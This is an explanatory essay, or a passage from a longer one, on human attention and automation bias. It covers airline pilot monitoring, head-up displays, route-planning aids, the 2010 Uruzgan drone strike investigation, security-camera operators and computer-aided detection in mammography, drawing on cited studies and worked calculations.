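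How much cross-checking an airline would lose by removing the second pilot depends on whether the two pilots watch different things. In the study with 418 mode changes, the pilot flying looked at 56% of the changes and the other pilot at 65%. If they looked independently, both would miss only about 15% of the changes (0.44 × 0.35). If they tended to look at the same changes, both could miss as many as 35%, not much less than the 44% the pilot flying missed alone.

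Pilots flying together seem to look at the same things. In *Concurrent pilot instrument monitoring in the automated multi-crew airline cockpit*, Jarvis compared 375 periods of manoeuvring with the autopilot on and off. When it was on, flying pilots spent far less time looking at the instrument that shows whether the aircraft is level, and more looking at the navigation display. Monitoring pilots shifted their gaze the same way instead of compensating. With the autopilot on, the two spent nearly the same time on the navigation display, 52.5 and 50.5 seconds on average.

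Having more pilots does not guarantee that one of them will notice a problem. In 2013 an airliner crashed on approach to San Francisco with more than the usual two pilots in the cockpit. None of them noticed in time that it had slowed to an unsafe speed, although the airspeed reading was in plain view. A second pilot can still help a great deal when the two compare what they see. In one of the experiments that Sarter reviews, the airspeed readings on the two pilots' displays slowly drifted apart. Crews whose pilots spent more time looking at each other's displays found the fault sooner.

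A lone pilot might daydream less than a monitoring pilot does now, if responsibility for the aircraft holds attention. But a lone pilot would also have to handle the radio, the checklists and any fault, and the pilots in Casner and Schooler's study missed most of their callouts when they were busy. Before removing the second pilot, airlines could improve monitoring by giving the two pilots different instruments to watch when the autopilot is on.

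## Pilots given head-up displays and recommended flight plans

Pilots can miss an obstacle outside while looking down at their instruments, or a falling airspeed while looking out of the window. Engineers designed the head-up display (HUD) to help with both problems. It projects airspeed, altitude and guidance symbols onto a sheet of glass between the pilot and the windscreen. Its optics make the symbols look as distant as the runway, so the pilot can see both without looking down or refocusing.

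Pilots using a head-up display (HUD) can attend to its symbols and miss what lies behind them. Fischer, Haines and Price (1980), in *Cognitive issues in head-up displays*, had eight airline pilots fly a Boeing 727 simulator through low visibility, turbulence and wind shear. Each pilot flew 18 approaches with a HUD and 13 with conventional instruments. After many routine landings, another aircraft unexpectedly moved onto the runway. Two of the eight pilots never saw it when using the HUD. Average response time was 4.13 seconds with the HUD and 1.75 seconds without it. An airliner landing at 140 knots covers about 170 metres in the extra 2.38 seconds.

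The same pilots held their course and glide path, a task they do on every landing, more accurately with the HUD in every condition. The display apparently impaired a task they almost never have to do, but the size of that effect is very uncertain, because two misses among eight pilots are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 3% to 65%.

### Symbols that hold attention

An early explanation, from the psychologist Stanley Roscoe, was that HUDs cause the eyes to focus too close, which blurs the world outside. But later experiments produced a similar problem on ordinary computer monitors, where the symbols and the scene are at the same distance, which suggests that the cause is attention rather than focus. *Head-up transition behavior of pilots with and without head-up display* offers some support for this, since seven of eight Boeing 727 pilots kept flying by the HUD after they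 had descended below the cloud and could have used the view outside.

Foyle, Dowell and Hooey (2001) measured the trade-off more closely in *Cognitive Tunneling in Head-Up Display (HUD) Superimposed Symbology*. They had 32 young men fly a simple simulator at 100 feet along a winding line of pyramids on the ground. A digital altitude reading appeared directly over the path, at least 7.7 degrees away from it, or not at all. Compared with having no reading, the men held their altitude better when the reading was over the path, but followed the path less accurately. When the reading was further away, they also held their altitude better than with no reading, and followed the path at least as well.

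Foyle and colleagues suggest that people do better when they have to move their eyes because the movement makes them aware of what they are attending to. When the digits overlap the ground, people may not notice that they have stopped attending to the ground. The overlapping reading was clearly harmful compared with readings in other positions, but the harm was only marginally significant compared with no reading (p = 0.08 in a two-sided test). Designers can use this result to place altitude digits, but not symbols that have to lie on top of the runway to be useful. The experiment did not test whether people notice unexpected events.

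A HUD can also draw attention away from the rest of the cockpit. Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Pilots' Reactions to Different Types of Alerts When Using Head-Up Displays*, tested 12 Airbus captains in a full-motion simulator. The captains responded more slowly with the HUD to an engine fire (3.98 seconds, compared with 3.57 without it) and to a landing-gear fault (5.42 seconds, compared with 4.69). They responded about equally fast either way to a wind-shear warning, which the HUD itself displayed. They also flew more accurately with the HUD. But every captain used the conventional display in the morning and the HUD in the afternoon, so practice may have improved their flying and fatigue may have slowed their responses.

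Steadier flying in bad weather seems worth delays of less than a second. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, a 1990 study of civil jet accidents between 1959 and 1989 concluded that head-up guidance could probably have prevented 31% of them. That estimate was made in hindsight, and airliners have changed a good deal since, but it is large enough that a rare failure to notice something on the runway would not by itself be a good reason to remove HUDs.

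### A tunnel that left attention to spare

Synthetic vision replaces the outside view with a computer-drawn picture of the terrain, which the pilot can use in cloud or darkness. Designers can add a "tunnel", a series of boxes drawn in the sky that the pilot flies through. The psychologist Christopher Wickens and others found that the tunnel improves flying but seems to hold pilots' attention.

Iani and Wickens (2004), in *Factors Affecting Task Management in Aviation*, tested whether a display that shows the flight path as a tunnel makes pilots miss other things. Forty pilots, mostly young, flew three curved approaches through mountains. Half had the tunnel, and the other half followed written commands on a panel below the terrain picture. During the last approach, a storm on a small map in the corner of the display changed direction. For half of each group, an air traffic controller also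 announced a thunderstorm on the shorter route. Afterwards, the researchers asked the pilots whether they had noticed the change.

| Noticed the storm's change of direction | Map only | Map and controller's call |
|---|---|---|
| With the tunnel | 40% | 80% |
| Without the tunnel | 0% | 40% |

Overall, pilots with the tunnel noticed the change three times as often as those without it, and they strayed from the flight path by an average of 15 metres rather than 203. They most likely noticed it more often because the tunnel made flying much easier, which left them attention for the map. Pilots without the tunnel struggled to stay on course, and most of them did not report noticing the change even when a controller had mentioned the storm.

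This is good evidence that an absorbing display does not have to cause attentional tunnelling. It is weaker evidence that pilots would notice a blocked runway, because the storm was on the same screen as the tunnel, whereas an aircraft missing from the terrain database would be visible only through the window. The tunnel display also put the instruments on top of the terrain picture, while the other display spread them out, so some of the benefit may have come from the layout.

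### Three levels of help with a storm

Advice can also narrow attention, even when the pilot has plenty of time and every relevant fact is available. The evidence comes from pilots who had to choose a new route around bad weather. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 airline pilots a program with weather maps, forecasts, and estimates of time and fuel for any route. The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. The researchers divided them into three groups of ten:

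- The sketching group drew their own routes, one waypoint at a time.
- The request group could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
- The automatic group had both of these tools, but a suggested route was already on the screen when they began.

All the pilots worked through the same four flights in the same order. The third, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, was designed to test them with a poor recommendation. Thunderstorms rose as high as 43,000 feet, well above the aircraft's limit of 33,000, and were changing unpredictably. The computer automatically suggested an eastern route between two severe storms. This route met the default limits of no turbulence and no rain only because the program treated the forecast as certain. If the storms grew, they could close the gap. A western route had some turbulence but was safer.

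The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group made each choice.

| | Sketching | Request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portland flight: took the computer's route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Portland flight: drew routes on both sides of the storm | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Oakland flight: took the slower southern route | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| San Antonio flight: took the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| San Antonio flight: worked out more than one kind of route | 5 | 3 | 9 |

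Four of the ten pilots in the automatic group chose the poor route, compared with one of the ten in the sketching group. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about 30% of the time. The pilots had also just seen two sensible suggestions, which may have raised their trust, and the researchers had picked the weather because the program would handle it badly. The result shows that a bad suggestion can lead experienced pilots to choose a poor route, but it gives only a rough idea of how many.

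On the Oakland flight, by contrast, the automatic group did better. Everyone in it took the faster northern route, while four pilots in the sketching group went south around a storm, where headwinds added about eight minutes to the flight and increased fuel use by about 3%. Three pilots in the sketching group had never looked at the map of winds.

Suppose one suggestion in a hundred is as bad as the San Antonio one, and the rest save as much time as the Oakland one. Automatic suggestions would save an average of about 3.2 minutes per flight (0.99 × 0.4 × 8) and cause an extra three pilots in every thousand to accept a poor route (0.01 × 0.3). The suggestions would be worth having unless accepting a poor route did as much harm, on average, as about 18 hours of delay. Flying between two growing thunderstorms could do that much harm. An airline would need to know how often its software fails,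 and how badly, before it could judge whether the suggestions are worth having.

### How a suggestion changed the search

It would be easy to say that the automatic group trusted the computer too much and stopped looking. On the Portland flight, something like that did happen. The computer's route went north of a storm and then turned towards the destination at a certain waypoint. Pilots who were drawing their own routes had to decide where to go from that waypoint, so they zoomed in and saw how close the early turn came to the storm. Several wondered aloud what would happen if the storm moved further than forecast, and six of the ten chose a wider northern route. All but two of the other 20 pilots looked at the finished route on the national map and concluded that it was fine. (It was, in this case.)

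On the San Antonio flight, the automatic group searched more than the other groups, and nine of the ten pilots worked out an alternative to the suggested route. Several plotted the western route but rejected it only because it showed moderate turbulence on the last third. They then accepted the suggested route without considering how it would turn out if the forecast was wrong. One of them said afterwards that the western route was better.

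These pilots compared the routes by forecast turbulence, and the suggested eastern route was almost certain to win that comparison because the program had chosen it to avoid forecast turbulence. The pilots needed to judge how far to trust the forecast, but the suggestion gave them no reason to do so. Telling them to consider alternatives would not have helped much, because most of the automatic group had already done that.

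Some pilots who planned by hand also chose poor routes. The only pilot in the sketching group who took the eastern route chose the best-looking next waypoint each time and never compared the whole route with a western one. Another flew all the way around the storms to the east, using 24% more fuel than the western route needed.

The researchers later repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, the ground staff who plan routes. From both groups' results, Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) concluded in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* that an early recommendation can affect how people assess the situation, as well as how they judge the alternatives. This matters more now that, as Karen Kwon reports in *Aerospace America*, some dispatchers use AI software to search for routes.

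A more recent experiment, *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024), found a larger effect. It had 32 professional pilots choose where to land when a power cut closed Hamburg airport. The system recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, but other pilots bound for Hamburg would also want to land there. The system had no data on traffic, and the researchers had told the pilots that it considered only what its table showed. Six of the eight pilots who got recommendations chose Hanover without considering traffic, compared with one of the eight who got only a table of airports. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (two-sided p = 0.04), but its size is very uncertain.

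### False alerts and missing alerts

Pilots have time to think about a suggested route, but cockpit alerts and checklists often call for quick action. Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues studied what happens when these are wrong. In *Electronic Checklists* (1992), Mosier, Palmer and Degani of NASA had crews deal with a simulated engine emergency. Of the crews whose electronic checklist automatically sensed the state of the aircraft, three-quarters wrongly shut down an engine, compared with a quarter of those with a paper checklist. The researchers concluded that crews had relied on what the checklist showed instead of gathering information from the aircraft itself. Each group had only a few crews.

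Skitka, Mosier and Burdick distinguished the two kinds of error in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), using students and a simplified flight task. All the students had gauges that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that monitored the gauges. When the aid failed to report an event, students with the aid noticed it 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the aid. Missing such an event is an omission error. When the aid gave advice that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time, which is a commission error.

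Professional pilots also made both kinds of error. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave airline pilots a false message that an engine was on fire, while the other engine indications were normal. Pilots shut the engine down, and many later remembered other signs of fire that had never appeared. This suggests that asking pilots afterwards why they acted is a poor way to find out whether they checked the other indications.

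A second crew member does not necessarily catch such errors, because two people who wait for the same alert can both miss an event when the alert fails. Skitka and colleagues found that pairs of students made as many errors of both kinds as students working alone. In 2001, Mosier and colleagues found that the problem persisted in professional two-pilot crews.

Holding students responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced their errors. Similar instructions made no significant difference to the airline pilots, perhaps because they already felt answerable for their flying. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may simply be more likely to say so. Training about automation bias reduced commission errors among students but not omission errors, and it had no detectable effect on professional crews. This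 may be because trained people can question a wrong alert but have nothing to prompt them when an alert is missing.

In all of these experiments, failures came far more often than they would on an airline flight. Pilots who meet several failures in an afternoon have more reason to check than those who meet one in a career, so the results could be too optimistic. They could also be too pessimistic, because nobody was in danger and pilots may be less careful in a simulator.

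### Advice after the pilot has a plan

If an early suggestion steers the search, the system could hold its suggestion until the pilot has searched. Some of Zhang's pilots proposed this. One compared it to good crew practice, in which a captain doesn't name a favourite airport until the first officer has named one, because a first officer who hears the captain's choice first will probably just agree. Earlier studies that Zhang and colleagues review found that delaying advice reduces overreliance, but people disliked the delay and got no help during the part of the task where they might have needed it most.

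Zhang and colleagues tried to help pilots during that part without recommending anything. A third group of eight pilots had a display that continuously highlighted possible problems at nearby airports, such as a crosswind, starting before the emergency. A fourth group had these hints and also got recommendations once the emergency began. Four pilots with hints alone chose Hanover without considering traffic, as did three with both, compared with one without AI and six with recommendations alone. The groups are too small to show that the hints reduced the problem.

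The hints also caused some bias. The system marked slightly wet runways at Berlin in red, and several pilots found the red hard to ignore even though they knew the runways were safe. A highlight narrows the choice less openly than a recommendation, but it still makes some options look worse.

Holding back recommendations did not slow pilots' decisions. In an engine failure, pilots with any of the three AI versions decided 85 to 119 seconds sooner than those with the plain table. When a passenger had a heart attack over the sea, pilots with both hints and recommendations decided fastest, on average 82 seconds sooner than those with recommendations alone, although this difference was only marginally significant. Many of them had already used the hints to pick an airport in case something urgent happened, so the recommendation confirmed their plan. Pilots who had no plan when the recommendation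 appeared had to check it before deciding.

Layton and colleagues suggested two other designs. The computer could show its best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot has to compare them. Or it could check a route the pilot has already chosen and warn, for instance, that it passes too close to a developing storm. The second design would not have drawn anyone towards the eastern route, and it might have warned the pilot who found that route unaided.

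To help, a critic would have to detect the danger. One that treated forecasts as certain would not have flagged the eastern route, and one without traffic data would not have flagged Hanover. A pilot might then take the lack of criticism as approval, which is another omission error. The advantage of a critic is that when it misses a danger, it leaves the pilot's own plan unchanged, whereas a recommender that misses one can suggest a bad plan the pilot would not otherwise have chosen.

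## Drone crews and security camera operators

A drone crew sees only what its camera is pointing at, whereas the airline pilots who chose a route around the storms could look up every relevant fact. People often compare the crew's view to looking through a drinking straw, and the comparison is fairly accurate. Through a straw 20 cm long and 6 mm wide, you could see a patch of ground 150 metres wide from 5 km away. A drone camera zoomed in far enough to show what people are holding may cover less than that.

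### What zooming in costs

The width of ground in the picture depends on the camera's distance from it and on the viewing angle:

ground width = 2 × distance × tan(half the viewing angle)

The line from the camera to the centre of the picture divides the view into two right-angled triangles, each covering half of the width. (When the camera looks down at a slant, the picture also takes in extra ground from front to back.)

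Suppose a drone is 5 km from a road and sends back a picture 640 pixels wide.

| Viewing angle | Width of ground in the picture | Length of a 5-metre pickup | Length of a 0.9-metre rifle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 4,140 m | under 1 pixel | under 1 pixel |
| 10° | 875 m | 4 pixels | under 1 pixel |
| 2° | 175 m | 18 pixels | 3 pixels |
| 0.5° | 44 m | 73 pixels | 13 pixels |

Zooming in from a 10-degree field of view to half a degree makes everything 20 times as long on the screen, but cuts the area in view by a factor of 400. At half a degree, the operator has some chance of recognising a rifle, but three vehicles in a line might not fit in the picture. If the operator stopped following a truck moving at 10 miles an hour, it would leave the picture in about five seconds.

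A 4K camera has more pixels, so it could show the same detail across 262 metres instead of 44, but that is still a small part of a valley. The 360-degree cameras on armoured vehicles have the same trade-off between detail and coverage.

### The Uruzgan strike

On 21 February 2010, US helicopters destroyed three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan. The vehicles were carrying more than 30 civilians, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010). A special forces commander had ordered the strike because he thought the passengers were Taliban fighters. A Predator drone crew had been watching the vehicles for over three hours, and a transcript of the crew's conversations is in the appendices to Major General Timothy McHale's report on his investigation for the US military. Holder's *The centrality of militarised drone operators in militarised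 drone operations* describes this as the only US drone operation whose details are public.

About a dozen US soldiers and 30 Afghan soldiers and police landed near the village of Khod at 3 a.m. to look for an explosives factory. Radio intercepts suggested that the Taliban were gathering to attack them. Two hours later, a gunship crew saw two vehicles meet in the dark and flash their headlights. The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error* reports that within six minutes the soldiers radioed that their commander intended to destroy the vehicles. Before attacking, the commander still needed evidence that the people inside were armed and posed an imminent threat.

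The passengers were shopkeepers, students, families and people seeking medical treatment, including as many as four children under six. They were Hazaras, an ethnic group the Taliban had persecuted, and were travelling together before dawn for safety.

The soldiers could not see the vehicles. The Predator's video went to its crew in Nevada and to a team of video analysts in Florida, who worked under a civilian contractor, according to the Los Angeles Times (2011). The analysts typed what they saw into a chat room. The crew's intelligence coordinator read their messages to the pilot, who radioed an air controller on the ground with the commander. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* reconstructs the messages from the investigation's files. Comparing what the analysts wrote with what the controller heard shows how much the information changed as it was relayed.

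| Time | What the analysts reported | What the pilot told the controller |
|---|---|---|
| 5:34 | A possible weapon | A possible rifle |
| 5:36 to 5:38 | One child, then two | Two possible children |
| 5:40 to 5:41 | A man helping a child into a vehicle | Possible use of human shields |
| 7:10 and after | Vehicles leaving the area, too far from the troops to be outflanking them | Nothing about this assessment |
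| About 7:38 | 21 men, no women, two possible children | The same, then "early teens" when the controller asked about age |

The crew thought they saw a scuffle in the back of the pickup and radioed a report of human shields without first checking with the analysts. The crew may have been looking at something other than the child. The analysts later agreed that the children were adolescents, then reduced the count to one. The controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

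The crew also explained away missing evidence. When the infrared camera showed a cold spot on each man's chest, the pilot suggested that the men were hiding weapons under their clothes. Later the passengers got out without rifles, and the crew guessed that the rifles were still in the vehicles.

Just before 7 a.m., two fighter jets flew over, and the vehicles turned west instead of continuing south towards Khod. The crew and the controller wondered whether the vehicles were trying to outflank the soldiers. The analysts, who were following the route on a digital map, wrote twice that they were not. The coordinator answered that it was too soon to tell, and the pilot never passed on the analysts' view. The pilot later told investigators that he had made the most conservative call, meaning the safest for the troops.

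A military lawyer reached the special forces operations centre at Kandahar shortly after 8 a.m., asked how far the vehicles were from the soldiers, and was told 12.8 km. The lawyer advised that there were insufficient grounds for a strike, and the centre decided to send other helicopters to stop and search the vehicles. The ground commander did not know any of this. His satellite phone was probably off to save its battery, so the centre could reach him only through the drone crew. At about 8:46 he had two helicopters open fire.

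The strike left up to 23 people dead and 12 injured, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan, and nobody found any weapons. Other US counts put the number of dead at 15 or 16, while village elders told the reporter David Cloud that 23 people had died, including boys aged three and four.

### How much the camera explains

McHale named four causes: ineffective command posts, the Predator crew's actions, the ground commander's decision to strike, and ill-defined terminology. He did not list picture quality. This seems broadly right, because the vehicles were on screen almost continuously and dozens of people were looking at them, but he probably understated the camera's role.

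The lawyer described the resolution as fairly poor. The analysts had no obvious wish for a strike, but they made mistakes too. They agreed with the crew about rifles that did not exist. One of the women on board later said that both men and women had got out to pray at about 6:15, but over an hour later the analysts were still reporting no women.

No zoom setting could have shown whether the vehicles were approaching Khod, so anyone who wanted to know had to look at a map. The vehicles and the soldiers were 12.8 km apart. To fit both into one picture, a camera 5 km away would need a viewing angle of 104 degrees, and each truck would be a quarter of a pixel long. A colonel at Bagram, who pressed Kandahar for a strike at 8:20, believed the vehicles were getting closer to the soldiers. He had not looked at a map and had missed an icon on the video that showed the direction of travel. His night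 operations chief believed the same until one of McHale's team pointed out that the vehicles had been about 5.5 km from the soldiers at the start and 15 km away when the helicopters hit them. (Holder puts the final distance at 21 km.)

Expectation causes more errors when the picture is poor. In an invented example, a crew has two separate detection tasks, spotting rifles and spotting children, and its sensitivity, d′, is 1 for both. A crew that expects fighters may accept weak evidence of a rifle (a criterion of c = −0.5) but demand strong evidence of a child (c = 1). By the formulas of signal detection theory, it would then report a rifle in 50% of the cases where there was none and miss 69% of the children. If a sharper picture raised d′ to 4, the same biased crew would report a rifle in only 7% of the cases where there was none and miss 16% of the children. The real crew showed this double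 standard. The pilot complained that the analysts were quick to call children and slow to call a rifle, and asked why they had not said "possible" child.

The crew saw women and children on the video soon after the strike, but this does not prove that the crew could have recognised them earlier. By then, survivors in bright clothing were standing in daylight and waving, which made them much easier to recognise than passengers in a vehicle before dawn.

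Much of the information was lost after someone had already observed it correctly. An observation had to pass from analyst to coordinator, pilot, controller and commander. If each of the four handovers passed on nine in ten reports unchanged, about a third would still be lost or altered before reaching the commander (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). In Uruzgan, reports that suggested a threat got through more easily than reports that suggested families were present.

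Command failures made it less likely that anyone would correct the error. The captain running the night shift at Kandahar had been in the job for three weeks, and the senior officers were asleep. His log has no entries for about two hours after 5:36. According to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's summary, the command posts failed to give the ground commander the evidence and analysis indicating that the vehicles were not hostile.

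It is less clear how much blame the drone crew deserves. McHale accused them of a bias towards using force, but a second investigation, by Brigadier General Robert Otto of the Air Force, concluded that McHale had overstated their part in the outcome. Holder warns that the transcript can easily give the impression that the crew ran the operation, because it records everything they said to one another but only what other people said to them. The crew seem to have been surprised by the final decision to strike.

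### The pirate and the parcel

The Uruzgan crew were looking hard for weapons. An experiment with security cameras shows how much people can miss on a clear picture when they are looking for something else. In *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness* (2014), Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer tested 84 infantry personnel who regularly monitored security cameras and 87 civilians who never had. Each person watched one screen and described anything suspicious aloud, as if to a colleague on the way to the scene.

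The video showed an alley where four people pushed one another about, made an apparent drug deal and stole a bicycle. Meanwhile, a woman walked into the background and looked straight at the camera. In the version shown to half of the participants, she left a suspicious parcel on the ground. In the other version, she wore a pirate costume, with an eye patch and a parrot on her shoulder. She was in view for nine seconds. In a pilot test, all 20 people who knew what to look for found her.

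When questioned afterwards, 66% of the participants could not report her correctly. The miss rate was 79% for the pirate, who had nothing to do with security, and 55% for the woman with the parcel.

| Share who missed the woman | With a parcel | As a pirate |
|---|---|---|
| Infantry | 61% | 76% |
| Civilians | 50% | 81% |
| Two-minute video | 58% | 72% |
| 43-minute video | 52% | 85% |

Some of these people had noticed someone, including one who described a man with a saxophone. When Näsholm and colleagues counted any mention of a background figure as a success, the overall miss rate fell to 39%, with 54% missing the pirate and 24% missing the woman with the parcel. The stricter score is more useful for security staff, because knowing only that a person walked past does not help them find a bomb.

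Forgetting does not explain the misses, because the miss rate was even higher in recordings of what people said during the video (80% by the strict standard). That figure is probably too high, since it is hard to describe a theft and a pirate at the same time, and a person asked to report threats could reasonably leave out the pirate.

Experience made no significant difference. Across both versions of the woman, about 68% of the infantry and 66% of the civilians missed her. Infantry with over ten years' experience did no better than the rest. By a conservative estimate, the infantry averaged about 250 hours of camera work, but all of it was in military settings. Knowing what looks wrong at the edge of a base may not help much in an alley.

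The length of the watch made no significant difference either. About 68% missed the woman after 43 minutes, and 65% after two minutes. This is surprising because attention reliably declines in laboratory vigilance tasks, but the experiment was a weak test of that decline. The long video showed an almost empty alley for 42 minutes and then a fight, which is likely to regain a bored viewer's attention. With about 85 people per group, the difference also had a margin of error of around 14 percentage points.

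Näsholm and colleagues raise the possibility that this kind of blindness depends on where operators direct their attention and hardly at all on how much attention they have left. If so, even a fresh operator who gives full attention to the theft would miss the parcel. Long watches can still impair detection. Näsholm and colleagues cite an experiment by Parasuraman in which people had to distinguish someone reaching for a gun from someone reaching for a hairdryer. Their detection declined over time only when the picture was degraded, which is a bad sign for drone video.

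### One person and many vehicles

Holder cites an estimate that operating one Predator or Reaper drone for 24 hours takes about 210 people. This helps explain why armed forces would like one person to supervise several vehicles that mostly steer themselves.

In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan describe an experiment in which people supervised 8, 12 or 16 Tomahawk missiles in flight. Performance and situational awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles, whether the pace was slow or fast. Air traffic control studies found a similar decline beyond 16 aircraft.

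A limit like this can arise from the time each vehicle needs. If each one needs 20 seconds of attention every five minutes, 8 vehicles take up 53% of the supervisor's time, 12 take up 80%, and 16 take up 107%, so some vehicles have to wait. The limit depends on the job. If each vehicle needed 40 seconds, 8 would overload the same supervisor. These averages understate the problem because vehicles tend to need help at the same moment, such as when they all reach the target area.

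With only one such vehicle, the supervisor would have nothing to do 93% of the time. Cummings and colleagues describe military operations as long inactive periods broken by bursts of urgent decisions, and list boredom among the risks of choosing the wrong level of automation. The missile experiment measured overload, though, so it provides little evidence of how much a bored supervisor misses. The criminologist Ray Surette has argued that watching security cameras can be intensely boring and that operators miss critical events as a result. Casner and Schooler found that the minds of airline pilots responsible for a single aircraft were wandering at over a third of spot checks.

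The captain on night duty at Kandahar usually had eight to ten operations to monitor at once. McHale called the captain's work that night "a pretty passive kind of watching". Boredom or inexperience might explain some of that passivity, and the captain said he had not thought it necessary to wake anyone.

Cummings and colleagues mention, but did not test, one possible remedy: switching off the automation for a set period every hour so that the supervisor has to take control. In the flight simulation with the engine gauges, ten minutes of manual work helped people notice later failures, but taking manual control of one vehicle could mean neglecting the other eleven.

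### Maps, second observers and shift changes

The best evidence for giving operators a wider view of the context comes from Uruzgan. The analysts who had a map beside the video worked out that the vehicles were leaving, and so did officers at Kandahar who had the route on a large screen. The people who were most wrong about the direction relied on the video or on what others told them about it. A map costs far less than a new camera and can show an area too large for any camera to cover in useful detail.

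An overlay on the video could save people from looking at the map, but a small symbol in the corner may not be enough, since the colonel missed an icon. Distance and travel time would probably have been more useful than an arrow. Estimates of how soon the vehicles could reach Khod ranged from 15 minutes (the ground commander) to about three hours (a helicopter pilot). At 10 miles an hour, a speed they had rarely exceeded earlier that morning, the vehicles would have taken 48 minutes to cover the 12.8 km in a straight line, and longer by road. Software could calculate the travel time continuously, but it could not identify who was in the vehicles. Any overlay could also cover part of the scene or hold the operator's attention, as digits on head-up displays can.

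A second observer with the same instructions would probably watch the theft too, much as paired airline pilots tend to look at the same instruments. The pair would then both miss the parcel more often than the 30% of the time expected if they watched independently. It seems better to give the second person a different job. Everyone in the pilot test found the woman because they were searching for her, so a drone team might benefit from having one analyst who looks only for signs that the people on the screen are civilians. This would not help the team notice things that nobody thought to look for.

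The Uruzgan operation already had second observers, and the analysts' commander in Florida doubled up every position when the number of vehicles grew. The extra people had only the same camera view, and the analysts' best observation reached the drone crew but not the soldiers, because the analysts had no direct line to them. The same weakness may have mattered in a strike a year later, which involved an analyst in Indiana, a crew in Nevada and a coordinator in California, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan*. The newspaper also points out that adding such people may slow down a strike when American lives are at risk. There was time to spare in Uruzgan, but there may not be when troops are already under fire.

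Rotating staff can restore alertness, and it might also bring in somebody who has not spent hours forming a view of the people on the screen. The lawyer at Kandahar is an encouraging example, though he also had legal training and a different question to answer. Two other staff changes that morning helped less. The Predator crew changed camera operators during the mission, but the new operator did not overturn the crew's view of the vehicles. The captain who took over the day shift at Kandahar was more experienced than his predecessor, but after a briefing from the night shift he too accepted that the passengers were probably hostile. A replacement who hears the existing explanation first may not be a very independent check, so it might be better to let the newcomer look at the video and map before the briefing.

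The military's remedies dealt mostly with training, procedure and language. General Stanley McChrystal, the US commander in Afghanistan, ordered changes to training before and during deployment, and asked the Air Force for guidance on using drones. The Army later warned that words like "flanking" can imply hostile intent without evidence. McHale also wanted to ban "military-aged male", because it had come to imply that a man was an enemy, and McChrystal agreed. In 2013, the journalist Nick Turse found that the term was still in use.

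## Radiologists and luggage screeners aided by computer marks

Breast cancer screening images are easier to search than drone video because they are still and show nearly everything that matters. Radiologists still miss an estimated 20% to 40% of cancers at the initial screening, according to *The message matters*. One reason is that few of the women they screen have cancer.

### Rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets appear less often, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues that varied how many images contained a target. People missed 7% of targets when half of the images had one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Fewer than 1% of screening mammograms (breast X-rays) show a cancer. When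 Evans and colleagues added a mammogram with a known cancer to a clinical reading session, trained readers missed it 30% of the time.

This effect depends on how often targets appear, not on how long someone has been looking, so it differs from the vigilance decrement. Most of it remained when researchers let people correct accidental key presses, which is evidence against an early explanation that people press the "no target" key out of habit before they can stop themselves. Wolfe and Van Wert proposed that people who expect few targets give up searching sooner and demand more evidence before reporting one. Both parts have support. When targets are rare, people make fewer eye movements and more often never look at the target, and signal detection analyses show a stricter criterion.

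### Marks on likely targets

Computer-aided detection software marks the parts of an image that look suspicious. Its makers hoped it could do the job of a second radiologist. American hospitals and insurers spent an estimated total of over $400 million a year on early versions, but studies in clinics found little improvement in the number of cancers detected.

Trafton Drew, Corbin Cunningham and Jeremy Wolfe looked for a possible reason in *When and Why Might a Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) System Interfere with Visual Search?* (2012). They tracked the eyes of 47 people with no medical training who searched noisy images for a target. For some of them, software marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the other items. In one experiment, the marks mainly showed where a target might be. They improved performance overall, but people with marks missed unmarked targets more often than people without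 marks missed equivalent targets. In the other experiment, the marks mainly helped people tell what an item was. They didn't improve performance or significantly increase misses of unmarked targets. In both experiments, people with marks looked at a smaller share of the image.

This fits the results for soldiers with target marks, who also overlooked unmarked things mainly when the marks saved them a lot of searching. Marks make unmarked targets rarer, so they would probably cause some extra misses even without the excessive trust in the software that Kunar blames.

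Kunar's own experiments show how large this change can be. Students searched 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which had a cancer that Kunar had added. Marks correctly picked out 60 of the cancers. Another 20 mammograms with a cancer had a mark in the wrong place, and the last 20 had no mark. Marks also appeared on 225 of the 900 healthy mammograms. Of the 695 mammograms without a mark, 20 contained a cancer, which is 2.9%, compared with 10% of the whole set. If the software had left only five cancers unmarked, the share would have been 0.7%. Better software leaves fewer cancers unmarked, but it also gives the reader less reason to search for the ones that remain.

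### Boxes around every item

Software can also direct attention without guessing which item is the target. In *Errors in visual search*, Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024) had people look for a letter T among Ls on a background textured like a mammogram. Some letters were too faint to see easily. Each display appeared twice, and on half of the repeats a yellow box surrounded every letter.

Showing each display twice let the researchers separate random misses from targets that a person would miss every time. Suppose someone misses 20% of targets on each showing. If the misses are random, the person will miss the same target twice in only 4% of cases (0.2 × 0.2). If the same targets defeat the person each time, the figure will be 20%. For anything in between, the share of targets that the person always misses is:

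d = (P₁₂ − P₁P₂) / (1 − P₁ − P₂ + P₁₂)

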